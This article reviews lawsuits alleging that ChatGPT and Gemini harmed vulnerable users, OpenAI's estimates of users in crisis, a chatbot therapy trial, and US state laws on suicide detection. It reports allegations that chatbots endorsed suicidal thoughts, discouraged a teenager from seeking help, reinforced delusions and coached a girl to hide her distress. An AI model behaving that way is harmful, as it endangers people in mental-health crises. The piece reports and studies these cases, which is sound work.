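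In February 2026 a San Francisco court began coordinating 12 cases against OpenAI, in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. The number of coordinated lawsuits had reached 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

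OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example of how the company now wants the model to reply to a frightened user who writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, states that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down and asks whether the user would talk to a friend, a doctor or a mental health professional. The reply both recognises and corrects the user's belief, which the models in Suzgun and colleagues' test often failed to do. But it invites the user to keep talking, and some of the lawsuits blame long conversations for the harm.

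### Failing someone in a suicidal crisis

Suicide rarely has a single cause, so these cases are hard to judge. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about suicidal thoughts. After his death, his parents sued, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and at times deterred him from seeking help.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a teenager's suicide and blames his misuse of it, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company says he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11 and that people he had turned to for help had ignored him. The family's lawyer called this response disturbing. The court has sealed the conversations that OpenAI submitted, so the public can't check either side's selection from them.

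If Raine had been suicidal for years, as OpenAI says in its defence, it is harder to show that ChatGPT caused his death. But if he told ChatGPT this, the defence could also count against the company, because his messages gave a much clearer warning of the danger he was in.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its software had sometimes failed to block harmful content because it underestimated how severe the content was, according to Kazinform's *California parents file lawsuit against OpenAI following son’s death*. The company also said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, according to Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025). This is a serious weakness because people are likely to have revealed the most in long conversations.

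Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. He had started reading the Roman philosopher Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, because he wanted to avoid anything harmful. His parents allege that over three months it steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They say that in late March he asked it directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities in the 23 days before he died.

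Mathias's father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character would suffer. The family says that police named Mathias's conversations with ChatGPT as a contributing factor. Their suit, filed in October 2026, is one of the 33 coordinated cases, and its allegations remain unproven.

By the parents' account, for most of those months ChatGPT would have had to detect that a boy's questions about philosophy had become questions about himself. After late March it would no longer have needed to infer this, but OpenAI would have needed a rule about whom to tell.

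### How many users are in danger

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent showed explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. With more than 800 million weekly users, the first two shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

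OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are difficult to measure. If its software detected 90 per cent of the 1.2 million people and wrongly flagged one in 200 of everyone else (both rates are invented), it would flag about 1.1 million people in danger and 4 million others. Roughly four alerts in five would be false. Showing all of them a helpline number does little harm. Deciding whether to call their parents or the police would be much harder, even though the Habib family says such a call should have happened.

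Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had already begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its more careful reasoning models and letting people name trusted contacts. The company then retrained its default model, GPT-5, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65 to 80 per cent less common. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the retrained model than from GPT-4o.

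The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of the replies, so experts often disagree about what a good answer is. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental-health conversations, GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines 92 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent before the update. None of these measures shows whether anyone became safer, and newer models have since replaced the one tested.

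ChatGPT Health came out after OpenAI had announced these improvements, but it still gave suicide alerts inconsistently in the independent scripted test by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

Neither the crisis figures nor the lawsuits show how often chatbots cause harm. Among 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning, some will die even if every reply is excellent, and their last conversations may look incriminating afterwards. Most bad replies never reach a court, because nothing happened or because nobody read the conversation. Even if only 1 per cent of those 1.2 million people received a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

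### Evidence that chatbots help

Chatbots can also help people, for example by prompting someone with a headache to go to hospital in time, but case reports almost never record this. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, so even a small average benefit could outweigh some rare harms, though that would be little comfort to the people harmed.

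The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed for treatment. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot, in 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Over four weeks, users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. The researchers supervised the conversations, which isn't possible for a consumer chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

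A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people may feel better when anything gives them regular attention. The trial was too small to tell us much about rare but serious harm. About half of the participants used the chatbot, and even if none of 100 users came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

A larger trial could test whether people are safer when a chatbot detects their distress more accurately. All participants would see crisis resources if they explicitly mentioned suicide, and a randomly chosen half would also get a model that asked about indirect signs of distress. The researchers would count how many people contacted a helpline, a clinician or someone they trusted.

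### What the law requires a chatbot to detect

California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to have a procedure for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts. A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from providing therapy and forbids licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states.

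The parents of a 13-year-old girl have used the California law to sue Google. They allege that its Gemini chatbot diagnosed her with severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*. She did not attempt suicide. Google replied that its search engine has long shown hotline information and that it has built the same protections into the AI features in search. The case may test whether a general assistant counts as a companion under the law.

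State governments are also relying on older consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026 eight states filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Their examples include dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT operates (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). No court has yet found the states' allegations true.

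Whether a company must warn anyone about what its chatbot detects is still disputed. In November, OpenAI told a federal court hearing cases about a mass shooting in Canada that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to report credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A therapist has few enough patients to question each one before deciding whether to report a threat, whereas a company with millions of alerts would have to rely largely on software. But if a company never passes on a warning, the person in danger has to ask for help themselves.

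The detection duties in California and New York apply when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. They probably would not have applied to the man who wanted to replace his salt or to Wan's questions about her medicine, because neither is known to have told ChatGPT that they wanted to die.
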